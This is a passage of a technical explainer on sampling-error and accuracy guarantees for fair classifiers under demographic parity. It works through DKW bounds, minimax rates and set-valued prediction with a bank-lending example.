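The noise also ensures that ties have probability zero among new applicants, so the proof can ignore ties among them. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) uses a different method for two labels. Its algorithm, FairBayes-DDP+, adapts to jumps in the gap as the cut-offs move and uses offsets when many people lie exactly on the boundary.

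### From the sample to new applicants

The bank chose its cut-offs to make the approval rates agree in the unlabeled sample, so that agreement is not evidence that the rates agree for other applicants. If the bank had fixed the cut-offs before seeing the sample, elementary sampling theory would be enough to finish the proof, because the approval rate in the sample would typically differ from the true rate r by about √(r(1 − r)/N_s). A bank that could approve any list of people after seeing the sample could always match the rates there and still treat new applicants very unequally.

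The bank has much less freedom than that, since with two labels it can only move one cut-off in each group. So it is enough to show that the sample rates are close to the population rates at all cut-offs at once, because they are then close at the cut-off the bank chose, however it chose it.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality provides such a bound. Take m independent observations from the same distribution. Let F(t) be the probability that an observation is at most t, and let F̂(t) be the share of the m observations that are at most t. For every u > 0,

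P( sup over t of | F̂(t) − F(t) | > u ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mu²),

where "sup" stands for the largest difference at any t. With 1,000 observations, there is at most a 2.5% chance that the sample share is off by more than 0.047 at any cut-off. The largest error averages at most about 1.25/√m, or 0.04 for 1,000 observations.

The inequality holds for every distribution because only the order of the scores matters. If F is continuous, each score can be replaced by the share of the population that scores no higher. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever F is, and the same people still fall below each cut-off. The largest error therefore has the same distribution for every continuous F. If F has jumps, there are fewer distinct places to cut, so the largest error cannot be larger than in the continuous case.

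*One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions* (2024) traces the result to a 1956 paper by Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz, and the tight constant to a 1990 paper by Massart. With Massart's constant, the bound holds even when the cut-off is chosen after seeing the data, and it is the same as Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for a single cut-off fixed in advance.

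For two labels, the proof is now almost complete. The gap in the population is at most the gap in the sample plus the largest error in each group. On average over samples with group sizes N_1 and N_−1, this gives

E[U(ĝ)] ≤ ε + 1.25/√N_1 + 1.25/√N_−1 + 2/N_min.

### A gap in the proof for three or more labels

With more than two labels, a person receives label k only if k scores higher than every other label, so the proof has to control several comparisons together. In the 2021 paper, Denis and colleagues bound the error for the combined event by adding up the largest errors for the separate comparisons, a step that isn't valid in general.

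Suppose a lender rates people as low, medium or high risk, and "low" beats "medium" for half of the people and beats "high" for half of the people, both in the sample and in the population. If these are the same half in the sample but opposite halves in the population, the lender rates 50% of the sample as low risk but nobody in the population. A random sample would hardly ever be this misleading, but adding up the errors in the two comparisons does not rule it out, because each error is zero.

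The theorem is still correct. Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory, which bounds sampling errors uniformly over sufficiently simple families of sets, covers sets defined by K − 1 cut-offs. It gives an error of order √(K/N_s) for any distribution, so the rate is still 1/√N and only the constant changes. Hou and Zhang use the same theory for two labels, where the family of possible classifiers has a single adjustable number.

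### Why the smaller group matters

The bank chooses the total number of records, N, but the number from each group, N_s, is random. It follows a binomial distribution with mean Nπ_s, where π_s is the group's share of the population. Denis and colleagues show that the average of 1/N_s, leaving out samples in which the group is absent, is at most 2/((N + 1)π_s), so 1/√N_s averages at most √(2/((N + 1)π_s)). The probability that a group is absent is (1 − π_s)^N, which quickly becomes negligible as N grows. Inserting these bounds gives the term C/√N, where C grows like one over the square root of the smaller group's share.

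With 2,000 records divided equally between two groups, the two sampling terms for two labels add up to 0.079. If only 100 of the 2,000 come from one group, the sum is 0.154. Adding 10,000 majority records would reduce it only to 0.137, whereas adding 900 minority records would reduce it to 0.068. A bank can therefore sample the minority more heavily, as long as it samples at random within each group. It should then take the population shares π_s from another source. Wrong shares don't affect the parity guarantee, but they reduce accuracy by dividing the adjustment badly between the groups.

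### Where the quality of the scores would have entered

The proof uses the scores p̂_k only to put people in order and never compares them with the true conditional probabilities p_k. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality holds for any distribution of scores, including that of the reversed scores within each group in the lending example. Errors in the estimated shares π̂_s do not affect the guarantee either, because they move the cut-offs and the bound covers every cut-off.

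The proof does require the labeled and unlabeled samples to be independent. Once the bank has trained the model, the scoring formula is fixed, and the scores of the unlabeled people are independent draws from the same distribution as the scores of future applicants, as the inequality requires. If the bank reuses the training records, the formula depends on the people it scores, and the inequality no longer applies. This fits the poor results that Denis and colleagues obtained without splitting the data.

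Since the argument needs so little, it transfers to related problems, including classifiers that return sets of labels. In regression, Charpentier and colleagues also obtain a bound that is independent of the quality of the initial predictor. It has the form

C(1/√N + M²/N),

where M measures how fine a grid of values the method uses. A finer grid therefore needs a larger unlabeled sample. The term C/√N also reappears in *Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025), which adds noise during the fitting to protect individual records. The paper likewise attributes this term to the difference between a distribution function and its sample version.

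### A bound for a single sample

The theorem limits the average unfairness over many possible samples, but a bank has only one. Denis and colleagues therefore also prove a version that holds with high probability. For a number δ between 0 and 1, let

C_δ = 4K √(2 log(4K/δ)).

The result requires a tolerance ε above √2 C_δ/√(π_min N) and at least 2 log(1/δ)/π_min² unlabeled records, where π_min is the smaller group's share. Under these conditions, one of two cases applies with probability at least 1 − (K + 2)δ.

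- The unfairness is within C_δ/√N_min of the tolerance, either above or below it.
- The unfairness is lower than that, and all the multipliers are zero, so the procedure has left the original classifier unchanged.

So the fitted classifier, like the optimal one, is not much fairer than the tolerance requires unless the original classifier already was.

The condition on ε excludes exact parity, but the same argument gives the upper bound on unfairness for that case too. Denis and colleagues point out that all tolerances from zero up to about 1/√(π_min N) give the same theoretical bound. If the smaller group has 1,000 people, this limit is about 0.03, so a bank gets no stronger guarantee by setting the tolerance at 0.001 than at 0.03.

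### How sharp is the bound?

Suppose the bank uses two labels, wants exact parity and has unlabeled data on 1,000 people from each group. For a confidence of 95%, (K + 2)δ must equal 0.05, so δ is 0.0125 and C_δ is about 28.8. Dividing C_δ by √1000 gives a bound of 0.91 on unfairness, which is practically useless because unfairness cannot exceed 1. The condition on the tolerance is even harder to meet, since at ε = 0.05 it requires an expected 660,000 people in the smaller group.

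Most of this comes from generous rounding in the proof. Four calculations for the same bank give very different answers.

| Calculation | Gap not exceeded with 95% probability | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Published constant | 0.91 | not specified |
| Same proof without the factor of 4 | 0.23 | not specified |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality applied directly | 0.096 | at most 0.081 |
| Exact law for a fixed approval rate of one half | 0.044 | 0.018 |

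The factor of 4 in C_δ covers ties, which contribute only 0.002 here. The published proof also counts K comparisons for each label, although two labels need only one, and it reserves some of the permitted failure probability for unlucky group sizes. When the group sizes are known, the bank can apply the inequality once to each group, with a failure probability of 2.5% for each. The two errors of 0.047 add up to 0.094, or 0.096 with ties included.

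The last row relies on a classical fact about sorted samples. Suppose the bank decides in advance to approve half of each group and sets each group's cut-off at the 500th of its 1,000 sorted scores. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the true share of the group below that cut-off follows a Beta distribution with parameters 500 and 501, whatever the scores mean. This share has a standard deviation of 0.0158, and the difference between the shares for two independent groups has a standard deviation of 0.022 and an average absolute value of 0.018.

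The direct bound is larger because it allows for the worst cut-off in each group and for errors that push the two rates as far apart as possible. In practice, errors in independent groups often partly cancel.

The method of Denis and colleagues uses the data to choose a single shift for both groups, so the approval rate isn't fixed in advance. In large samples, the error is still nearly the same when the common rate is one half and the scores are continuous near the cut-offs. In the lending example, changing the shift changes the true gap by 2.5 times as much, so a typical error of 0.022 in the gap means the fitted shift misses its ideal value of 0.1 by about 0.009.

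The error also depends on how selective the bank is. If it approves 10% of each group instead of 50%, the average gap falls from 0.018 to 0.011. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky--Kiefer--Wolfowitz--Massart inequality* (2024) gives refined bounds that reflect this. For cut-offs where the approval rate is close to r, the main term in these bounds is proportional to √(r(1 − r)), which is 40% smaller at a rate of 10% than at 50%.

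These differences matter when a bank decides how much data to collect. To keep the gap within 0.05 of exact parity with 95% probability, a bank would need about 330,000 people per group according to the published constant, about 3,600 according to the direct inequality, and about 770 according to the exact law at a rate of one half. The theorem is reliable for the rate at which the error shrinks, but its constant is a poor guide to sample size. The lecture slides *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification and regression* (Denis, 2025) leave the constant unspecified.

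### FaiREE: choosing cut-offs by the exact law

The exact law can also guide the choice of cut-offs, as in FaiREE, an algorithm by Li and colleagues for classifiers with two labels and two groups. FaiREE sorts each group's calibration scores and considers pairs of cut-offs, one position from each sorted list. It uses the Beta distribution to calculate the probability that each pair's true gap exceeds the tolerance, and keeps the pairs for which this probability is small enough. It then selects the remaining pair with the lowest estimated risk, a step that requires outcomes even when the criterion is demographic parity.

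For demographic parity, each group must have at least log(δ/2)/log(1 − ε) people, rounded up, where δ is now the permitted probability of failure. With a tolerance ε of 0.05 and a δ of 5%, the minimum is 72 people. Equal opportunity has the same minimum, but for demographic parity everyone in the group counts toward it.

The minimum of 72 people per group is smaller than the 770 required under the exact law because it guarantees only that at least one acceptable pair of cut-offs exists, and that pair may be useless. With 72 people per group, the bank can set each group's cut-off at the highest score in its sample. The chance that more than 5% of a group scores higher is 0.95 to the power of 72, or 2.5%. With 95% probability, both approval rates are therefore at most 5%, and so is the gap, but the bank lends to almost nobody.

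FaiREE also chooses a pair from its list after seeing the data. Each pair has a small chance of failing, but the algorithm may happen to select one that fails, so FaiREE divides the permitted failure probability by the number of pairs. With 1,000 pairs, this raises the minimum group size from 72 to 207. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality avoids this division because it covers all cut-offs together.

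Their experiments suggest that the allowance for sampling error is worth making. They simulated samples of 1,000 people with heavy-tailed features and compared FaiREE with FairBayes, which adjusts the cut-offs without this allowance. The criterion was equal opportunity, with a tolerance of 0.08. In the first simulation, FairBayes left an average gap of 0.117, and the gap exceeded 0.265 in 5% of runs. FaiREE left an average gap of 0.028, and the gap exceeded 0.073 in 5% of runs, but accuracy was 0.621, compared with 0.663 for FairBayes. In a second simulation, the gap exceeded 0.676 in 5% of runs with FairBayes and 0.075 in 5% of runs with FaiREE, and accuracy differed by only about one percentage point.

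### Aiming below the tolerance

A bank that needs the gap to stay below a given tolerance can fit the classifier to a stricter one. Hou and Zhang subtract a safety margin from the tolerance that holds simultaneously for all the classifiers their algorithm can choose. Their formula is very conservative, and they say they did not look for the smallest margin. For demographic parity with 1,000 people per group and 95% confidence, it gives a margin of about 12, while the largest possible gap is 1.

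Almost all of this margin comes from a general term that also covers classifiers that don't take the sensitive attribute as input. When the classifier does take it as input, each group has a simple cut-off, so a bound from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality can replace that term and reduce the margin to 0.094. To keep the true gap below 0.10, the bank would fit the classifier so that the gap in the sample is at most 0.006.

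No method can make such a guarantee useful at every tolerance. Hou and Zhang prove that when the tolerance is small compared with the sampling error, any method that meets it with high probability has a substantially higher risk than the best fair classifier on some distributions. For example, a bank that must be certain of exact parity has to ignore the scores, because it can't learn the groups' score distributions exactly from a finite sample. It could approve everyone, approve no one or hold the same lottery for all applicants.

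### Checking the gap on new people

A bank can estimate the gap more precisely than with these bounds alone by running the finished classifier on a fresh unlabeled sample from the same population and counting the approvals in each group. Like the correction, this audit needs no outcomes. Because the classifier was not fitted to the new sample, the standard margin of error for a difference between two proportions applies. With 1,000 new people per group and approval rates near one half, the margin at 95% confidence is about 0.044 in either direction. With 10,000 per group, it is 0.014.

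This audit can't reuse the unlabeled sample that the correction was fitted on, because fitting brings the gap on that sample close to the tolerance. Even on fresh data, a classifier that satisfies parity exactly will usually show some measured unfairness. Denis and colleagues measured unfairness on 1,000 held-out records, about 500 per group, in their simulations with six labels. With samples of that size and six equally common labels, the largest of the six measured gaps would average about 0.04 even if the classifier satisfied parity exactly. If the bank adjusts the classifier again after seeing the audit result, it needs another fresh sample to check the new version.

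## What can be guaranteed about accuracy?

The parity guarantee holds even if the scores are reversed, but no comparable guarantee limits the number of mistakes. The bank's risk above that of the Bayes classifier has two parts. The first is the difference in risk between the best classifier within the tolerance and the Bayes classifier. The second is the additional risk from having to learn the probabilities and the multipliers from finite samples.

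In the lending example with equal groups, exact parity raises the error rate from 0.2875 to 0.3000, or 125 extra mistakes per 10,000 applicants. More data can't reduce this increase, since both classifiers already use the true conditional probabilities.

### The price of parity

The bank could close the gap in approval rates by changing decisions only in the smaller group, and each changed decision adds at most one mistake. Enforcing parity therefore need not lower accuracy by more than the gap times the smaller group's share of the population. In the lending example this limit is 0.125. The actual loss is a tenth of that because the reversed decisions are close ones, where approval and denial are almost equally likely to be correct.

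Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification*, derive an exact formula for one family of populations. Their features are whole curves, such as measurements taken over a day, but the formula also covers a single normally distributed feature. Within a group, people with the two outcomes have different averages and the same spread. Let M be the distance between the averages in standard deviations, q the share of the group with the positive outcome and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A classifier that approves people whose features are at least c times as likely under the positive outcome has the risk

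(1 − q) Φ(−M/2 − log(c)/M) + q Φ(−M/2 + log(c)/M)

in that group. The Bayes classifier sets c to (1 − q)/q, and parity moves c away from this value.

Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large group would repay, and M is 2. The Bayes classifier then has a risk of 15.4%, and the best classifier with exact parity has a risk of 18.1%, so parity adds 2.7 percentage points. If M grows until the features predict the outcome perfectly, the Bayes risk falls to zero. The best risk with parity is still 10%, because the bank must refuse some people who would repay or approve some who would default. Better features can therefore increase the risk that parity adds, even as they reduce the total number of mistakes.

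Experiments on real data show only the combined accuracy loss from the parity constraint and estimation error. In *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban ran their algorithm on the Adult census data at several disparity tolerances. Accuracy fell from 80.8% at a tolerance of 0.14 to 79.1% at a tolerance of zero. Tightening the tolerance from 0.14 to 0.12 reduced accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and tightening it from 0.02 to zero reduced it by 0.3. Most of the loss probably comes from the parity constraint, since the estimation problem is similar at every tolerance.

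### Why the theorems bound the fair-risk

Subtracting the risk of the best fair classifier from the risk of the fitted one can understate the accuracy lost to estimation, because a classifier that violates parity can make fewer mistakes. In the lending example, the Bayes classifier ignores the constraint and makes 125 fewer mistakes per 10,000 applicants than the best classifier with exact parity. A fitted classifier that misses parity slightly can gain in the same way, which can make the difference small or even negative.

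The fair-risk removes this advantage by charging for the gap. With two labels, and group 1 favoured by the Bayes classifier, it simplifies to

fair-risk(g) = R(g) + δ [G(g) − ε],

where G(g) is the gap in approval rates and δ is the optimal shift. At exact parity δ is 0.1, so the Bayes classifier has a fair-risk of 0.2875 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.3125. The best fair classifier has the lowest possible fair-risk, 0.3000.

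For two labels, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban write the excess over this minimum as a sum over everyone whose decision differs from the optimal fair decision. Each of these people contributes twice the distance between their true conditional probability and their group's optimal cut-off, so no term is negative and people near the cut-off contribute little.

Hou and Zhang object that this measure may understate how hard fair classification is when a classifier is fairer than it needs to be. Suppose the bank tolerates a gap of 0.10 but fits its classifier to exact parity, and the classifier makes 80 more mistakes per 10,000 applicants than the best one within the tolerance. Its gap is 0.10 below the limit, so with δ at 0.06 the charge is −0.006, which offsets 60 of those mistakes. The excess fair-risk is then only 20 per 10,000.

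To recover the ordinary risk, Hu and colleagues split its distance from the optimum into two parts:

|R(g) − R(g\*)| ≤ excess fair-risk of g + |δ| × |G(g) − G(g\*)|.

They call the second part the disparity cost. The two parts can differ greatly in size. With perfect scores and 1,000 unlabeled people per group, the lending bank typically misses the ideal shift by 0.009 and the intended gap by 0.022. The excess fair-risk is about one mistake per 10,000. The ordinary risk changes by about 22 per 10,000, rising if the bank overcorrected and falling if it left some unfairness in place.

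### The bound and its four terms

Denis and colleagues bound the excess fair-risk for any number of labels. Let ĝ be the fitted classifier and g\* the best classifier within the tolerance. Then, on average over the samples,

E[fair-risk(ĝ)] − fair-risk(g\*) ≤ C { E‖p̂ − p‖₁ + Σ_s E|π̂_s − π_s| + log(N)/√N + u }.

The constant C depends on the number of labels and the smaller group's share. The theorem requires the true conditional probabilities to satisfy the no-ties assumption and the unlabeled sample size N to satisfy N/log(N) ≥ 2/π_min². If the smaller group makes up 20% of the population, N must be at least about 300.

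The term E‖p̂ − p‖₁ is the average score error, where each person's error is the sum over all labels of the distance between the score and the true conditional probability. It appears because the classifier picks the label with the highest estimated value. If another label is truly better, the errors in the two labels' scores must add up to at least the true difference in value between the labels. With two labels and each score off by 0.05, the sum is 0.10. If the cut-offs are correct, each decision then adds at most 0.10 expected mistakes.

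The second term is the error in the estimated group shares. With 10,000 unlabeled records and a minority share of 20%, it is about 0.006. The term log(N)/√N comes from fitting the multipliers to a sample. It is 0.092 for 10,000 records and 0.014 for a million. The last term, the size of the added noise, is negligible.

Only the score error depends on the labeled sample. If this error tends to zero as the labeled sample grows, and the user also lets u shrink, the risk of the fitted classifier tends to that of the best fair classifier as both samples grow. This consistency result holds for the ordinary risk because the fitted gap tends to the tolerance whenever the constraint affects the classifier, so the penalty tends to zero.

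### Why the score error can't be removed

A lender that scores applicants at random still gets the parity guarantee. If it approves half of each group, its risk is 0.5 in every population. In a population where the features determine the outcome and both groups repay at the same rate, the best fair classifier makes no mistakes, so the lender's excess risk is 0.5 however large the unlabeled sample is. An accuracy bound that held for every distribution and every set of scores would have to allow an excess risk of 0.5, which would make it useless for good scores too.

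Requiring the lender to train its model properly doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there are a million equally common kinds of applicant, half of them in each group. In each group, half of the kinds always repay and the others always default, and the outcomes of similar kinds don't help predict a kind's outcome. Approving exactly those who repay satisfies parity and has zero risk. But a labeled sample of 10,000 records covers at most 1% of the kinds, and any method's decisions on the rest are no better than guesses, so its risk is about 0.495. For any sample size, there is a population with enough kinds to keep every method's risk near one half.

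The lender can still measure the classifier's risk after fitting it. With 1,000 fresh labeled records and a risk near 0.3, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 0.03, whatever the distribution. This test needs outcomes for a random sample of applicants, including those the classifier would refuse. It measures only the total risk, not how many of the mistakes a better model could have avoided.

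### Smoothness and the number of features

A guarantee about the score error needs an assumption that lets the lender learn about one applicant from others. Denis and colleagues assume that the true conditional probabilities are Lipschitz, meaning that they change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two people's features. With d features, standard methods such as local averaging then achieve

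E‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≤ C n^(−1/(2+d)).

The exponent comes from a trade-off between two errors. To score an applicant, the lender averages the outcomes of people whose features lie within some distance h. These neighbours' probabilities may differ from the applicant's by an amount proportional to h. There are roughly nh^d neighbours, so the random error of the average is about 1/√(nh^d). The two errors balance when h = n^(−1/(2+d)).

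With two features and 10,000 labeled records, h is 0.1, there are about 100 neighbours, and both errors are about 0.1. With 20 features and a million records, h is 0.53 and there are only three or four neighbours. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, those neighbours may be more than half the range away. Halving the error takes 16 times as many records with two features, and about four million times as many with 20.

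Ignoring logarithms, the bound scales with the larger of n^(−1/(2+d)) and 1/√N. With two features and 10,000 labeled records, 100 unlabeled records are enough to keep the second term from dominating, or about 8,000 if the term is log(N)/√N. Beyond that point, the number of labeled records limits the bound, and Denis and colleagues note that the rate equals the best possible one for classification without a fairness constraint.

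These figures describe the hardest populations that the Lipschitz assumption allows. A model with the right structure needs far fewer records to reach the same accuracy. If a logistic regression with 20 coefficients describes the population correctly, a million records give a typical error of roughly √(20/1,000,000), or 0.004. But the lender can't be sure in advance that its model has the right structure.

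### Few people near the cut-off

An error of 0.05 in a score can change the decision only for someone within 0.05 of a cut-off, but the bound counts every score error. A margin condition limits how many people are that close. Denis and colleagues use a simple version, in which the difference between any two labels' true conditional probabilities has a bounded density in each group. The share of people within a small distance t of a tie is then at most proportional to t.

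In the lending example, suppose every score is off by at most 0.05 and the cut-offs are correct. At worst, the bank makes the wrong decision for everyone within 0.05 of a cut-off, which is 12.5% of each group. Each wrong decision adds 0.05 expected mistakes on average, so the excess fair-risk is at most 0.00625, compared with 0.10 from the argument without a margin condition. If the score errors are five times smaller, both the number of wrong decisions and the average number of expected mistakes each one adds fall by a factor of five, so the excess fair-risk falls by a factor of 25.

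Denis and colleagues turn this into a faster rate for any positive tolerance. Their bound becomes

C { E‖p̂ − p‖²_∞ + log²(N)/N + u² },

where the score error is now the largest error anywhere. An average would not be enough, because errors concentrated near the cut-offs do the most damage. For Lipschitz probabilities, the rate is the larger of n^(−2/(2+d)) and 1/N, up to logarithms. The table ignores constants and logarithms and assumes that the unlabeled sample is large.

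| Features | Labeled records | Rate without margin condition | Rate with margin condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 1,000,000 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

The condition helps most where the scores are already good. With 20 features, even the squared rate is too large to be useful in practice.

### What no method can beat

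A different algorithm might conceivably do better than these rates. A minimax lower bound rules this out by showing that every method has at least a certain error on some population in a given class. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban prove such a bound for demographic parity with two labels and two groups. They use a more general margin condition, in which the share of people within a distance t of the optimal group cut-offs shrinks like t^γ. A larger γ means fewer people near the cut-offs. For Lipschitz probabilities, and when the constraint affects the optimal classifier, the excess fair-risk of any method is at least of the order of

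n^(−(γ+1)/(2+d)) + n^(−(γ+1)/(2γ)).

The first term is the usual error from estimating the probabilities. When γ equals 1, it matches the faster rate of Denis and colleagues, up to logarithmic factors. The second term is the error from locating the cut-offs. It arises only under the fairness constraint, because without the constraint the cut-off is always one half. The proof that this error is unavoidable uses two populations that have different optimal cut-offs but are so similar that no method can reliably tell them apart from n records. Any method must therefore choose a poor cut-off for at least one of them.

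When γ is large, few decisions are close, which makes ordinary classification easier but the cut-offs harder to find. Moving a cut-off then changes few decisions and hardly affects the gap, so approval counts give little information about where the cut-off belongs. The second term dominates when γ is larger than 1 + d/2. With four features, a γ of 4 and 10,000 records, and ignoring constants, the first term is 0.0005 and the second is 0.003. With a γ of 1, the second term is 1/n, and the constraint doesn't slow the overall rate.

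The extra error also disappears if the Bayes classifier is already within the tolerance, or if the gap jumps across the tolerance at the optimal cut-offs because many people are tied there. Such a jump is easy to locate. The paper's algorithm, FairBayes-DDP+, achieves the lower bound up to a constant in all these cases, so the rate can't be improved without stronger assumptions.

### The cost of staying below the tolerance

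The classifiers in these results may overshoot the tolerance slightly. Hou and Zhang instead compare classifiers that stay below it with high probability, which lets them bound the ordinary excess risk directly. Their bound contains the errors in estimating the probabilities, as well as the multiplier times the safety margin that the bank subtracts from its tolerance.

With 1,000 people per group, the lending bank has to aim for a gap of 0.006 to keep the true gap below 0.10. Even with perfect scores, this adds about 74 mistakes per 10,000 applicants compared with the best classifier at a gap of 0.10. Hou and Zhang's parity guarantee is distribution-free, but their accuracy guarantee requires a margin condition and further assumptions about how the gap changes with the cut-offs. The accuracy guarantee also excludes cases where the Bayes classifier's unfairness is very close to the tolerance,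 because the data may not show whether a correction is necessary.

Hou and Zhang's simulations for equal opportunity show the same loss of accuracy. They used 1,000 records for training and 1,000 for calibration, set the tolerance at 0.08, and compared their method with a plug-in rule that has no safety margin. When the classifiers were not given group membership, the best fair classifier had an error rate of 26.3%. The plug-in rule had an error rate of 27.2%, but its gap exceeded 0.202 in 5% of runs. Their method had an error rate of 31.2%, and its gap exceeded 0.091 in 5% of runs. The plug-in rule's error rate is lower partly because its gap often exceeds the tolerance.

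### When the group has to be predicted

Xian and Zhao analyse a more general setting in which the classifier may have to predict the group as well as the outcome. They separate three sources of error and bound the ordinary risk.

When the scores are the only source of error, the excess risk is at most E‖p̂ − p‖₁, with no unknown constant and no smoothness assumption. The fitted classifier has the lowest risk within the tolerance when risk is computed from the scores. Its true risk can exceed the optimum only if this computed risk is wrong for the fitted classifier or for the best fair classifier, and the score errors limit how wrong it can be for either. Parity still holds exactly because this part of the analysis assumes that the groups and the feature distribution are known.

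Errors in predicting the group are more serious. Let e be the largest average distance, across groups, between the predicted and true membership probabilities after each is divided by its mean. The unfairness can then reach ε + e, and the excess risk is at most 2e/(ε + e) if the risk of any single decision is at most 1. When e is 0.001, the limit on excess risk is 0.02 at a tolerance ε of 0.10 and 0.18 at 0.01.

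The tolerance ε appears in the denominator because the best fair classifier may have a gap of ε + e when measured with the predicted groups. Mixing that classifier with a constant decision, such as approving everyone, can reduce the measured gap to ε if the constant decision has weight e/(ε + e). This weight is close to 1 when ε is small relative to e. Xian and Zhao construct a population for demographic parity in which the loss is this large, up to a constant factor.

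Hou and Zhang's lower bounds for equal opportunity are consistent with this. When the classifier uses the group as an input, the multiplier is at most 1. When it doesn't, the multiplier is on the order of 1/ε for some populations, and the excess risk of any method includes an extra term for predicting the group.

The third source is the finite unlabeled sample. Its contribution to Xian and Zhao's risk bound shrinks like 1/√N, but part of it has a factor of 1/ε, so the bound becomes useless at exact parity (ε = 0). The fair-risk bound of Denis and colleagues has no such factor, because their classifier is always given the group.

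Xian and Zhao show that calibration can stop errors in individual predictions from adding to the unfairness. This holds if the predicted share of each group is correct on average among people with the same scores and the same predicted group probabilities. They don't prove a matching improvement in the risk bound, and calibrated scores can still predict poorly. In the lending example, a model that gives everyone in group A a score of 0.6 and everyone in group B a score of 0.4 is correct on average in both groups, but the best classifier with exact parity that uses these scores has a risk of 0.5.

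Zhang and colleagues (2026) cover several labels and classifiers that don't take the group as an input, without the no-ties assumption. The entropy term in their method, weighted by τ, adds at most τ log K to the risk, which is 0.008 for five labels and a τ of 0.005. A smaller τ reduces this term but increases the part of the bound that comes from errors in the models and the samples, because that part contains 1/τ. When τ is chosen to balance the two, the bound on the excess risk is of the order of the square root of the combined error. A combined error of 0.01 then gives a bound of about 0.1, ignoring constants. Xian and Zhao's bound grows only in proportion to the score error, which suggests that the square root comes from the smoothing and its analysis.

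## What changes when the classifier may return several labels or decline to answer?

A set-valued classifier returns a set of candidate labels instead of just one. This helps when several labels are about equally likely for a person, because any single choice would often be wrong. *Confidence sets with expected sizes for Multiclass Classification* (Denis and Hebiri, 2016) gives the example of image annotation, which can involve hundreds of labels, some of them easy to confuse. The bank's classifier has only two labels, "will repay" and "will default". It can return both for an applicant whose chances of repaying are close to even and leave the decision to a loan officer.

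The risk of a set-valued classifier Γ, P(Y ∉ Γ(X, S)), is the probability that the set it returns leaves out the true label. The classifier's size, E|Γ(X, S)|, is the average number of labels in the set. Larger sets have a lower risk, which falls to zero if the classifier always returns every label, so Denis and Hebiri fix the average size at a target β and minimize the risk.

The best sets include label k whenever its true conditional probability is at least t. The threshold t is the same for all people and all labels, and is set so that the average set size is β. Adding a label to someone's set reduces the risk in proportion to that label's probability, but every added label increases the average size by the same amount, so the sets should include the labels with the largest probabilities across all people. Giving everyone the same number of labels adds unlikely ones for people whose label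 is already clear. In a simulation with ten equally common labels and a β of 2, Denis and Hebiri found that the best sets missed the true label 5% of the time, compared with 9% for sets of each person's two most likely labels.

Finding the threshold t only requires counting how many predicted probabilities exceed it, so unlabeled records are enough. Conformal prediction, a popular alternative, limits the risk that a set of labels misses the true one and minimises the size of the set. It needs a second labeled sample to check how often the sets contain the true label.

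In the lending example, where repayment probabilities run from 0.2 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B, a β of 1.2 gives a common threshold of 0.42. The 20% of applicants in each group with a repayment probability between 0.42 and 0.58 get both labels. The risk is 0.1955, compared with 0.2875 for the best single labels. But the set includes "will repay" for 72.5% of group A and only 47.5% of group B.

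### Parity for sets of labels

Cohen and colleagues extend demographic parity to sets by requiring that each label be included equally often in every group:

P(k ∈ Γ(X, S) | S = s) = P(k ∈ Γ(X, S)) for every label k and group s.

Unfairness here is the largest difference between any two groups in how often the classifier includes a label in the set it returns. If every set contains exactly one label, this is the same as the definition for ordinary classifiers.

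When a classifier can return a set of labels, including one of two labels at equal rates across groups no longer guarantees equal rates for the other, because the two labels' inclusion rates don't have to add up to one. A classifier could include "will repay" for 70% of both groups, but "will default" for 50% of one group and 70% of the other, so each label needs its own constraint.

A group's inclusion rates, summed over all labels, equal its average set size. Parity therefore also makes the average set size equal across groups, so one group can't receive vaguer answers than another in the sense of larger sets on average.

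### The most accurate fair sets

The task is now to minimise the risk under parity and an average size of at most β. Cohen and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers again. A number λ ≥ 0 is the charge for size, and a number γ_ks is the charge for including label k in group s. For each label, the charges γ_ks add up to zero over the groups, so they cancel for any classifier that satisfies parity. Collecting the terms gives

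L(Γ) = 1 − λβ − Σ_k Σ_s E[ 1{k ∈ Γ(X, s)} · ( π_s [p_k(X, s) − λ] − γ_ks ) | S = s ],

where 1{k ∈ Γ(X, s)} equals 1 if the set contains label k and 0 otherwise. To make L as small as possible, the classifier includes a label whenever the expression in round brackets is positive. Ignoring ties, the optimal sets are

Γ*(x, s) = { k : p_k(x, s) ≥ λ + γ_ks/π_s }.

The multiplier λ controls the size of the label set, and the γ_ks raise or lower each group's thresholds to achieve parity. For each label, the average threshold across groups, weighted by group share, is λ. As with single labels, the threshold moves further in a smaller group.

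To find the multipliers, one minimises the convex function

H(λ, γ) = Σ_k Σ_s E[ ( π_s [p_k(X, s) − λ] − γ_ks )₊ | S = s ] + λβ,

where (z)₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The slope of H in the direction of λ is β minus the average size, so the size equals β at the minimum. The slope in the direction of γ_ks is minus the inclusion rate of label k in group s. Since the charges for a label must add up to zero, raising γ_ks in one group means lowering it in another, and H changes in proportion to the difference between the two inclusion rates. At the minimum this difference is zero for every pair of groups.

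For the bank, λ is 0.42. The threshold for "will repay" rises to 0.52 in group A and falls to 0.32 in group B, while the threshold for "will default" falls to 0.32 in A and rises to 0.52 in B. Each label now appears in 60% of the sets in both groups, and the risk rises to 0.2080.

The correction also changes who gets both labels. Without parity, these were the applicants whose outcome was hardest to predict, but now they are those with repayment probabilities between 0.52 and 0.68 in A and between 0.32 and 0.48 in B. An applicant from A with a probability of 0.51 gets only "will default", although repayment is slightly more likely. A loan officer would be wrong to read a double label as "about even" in either group.

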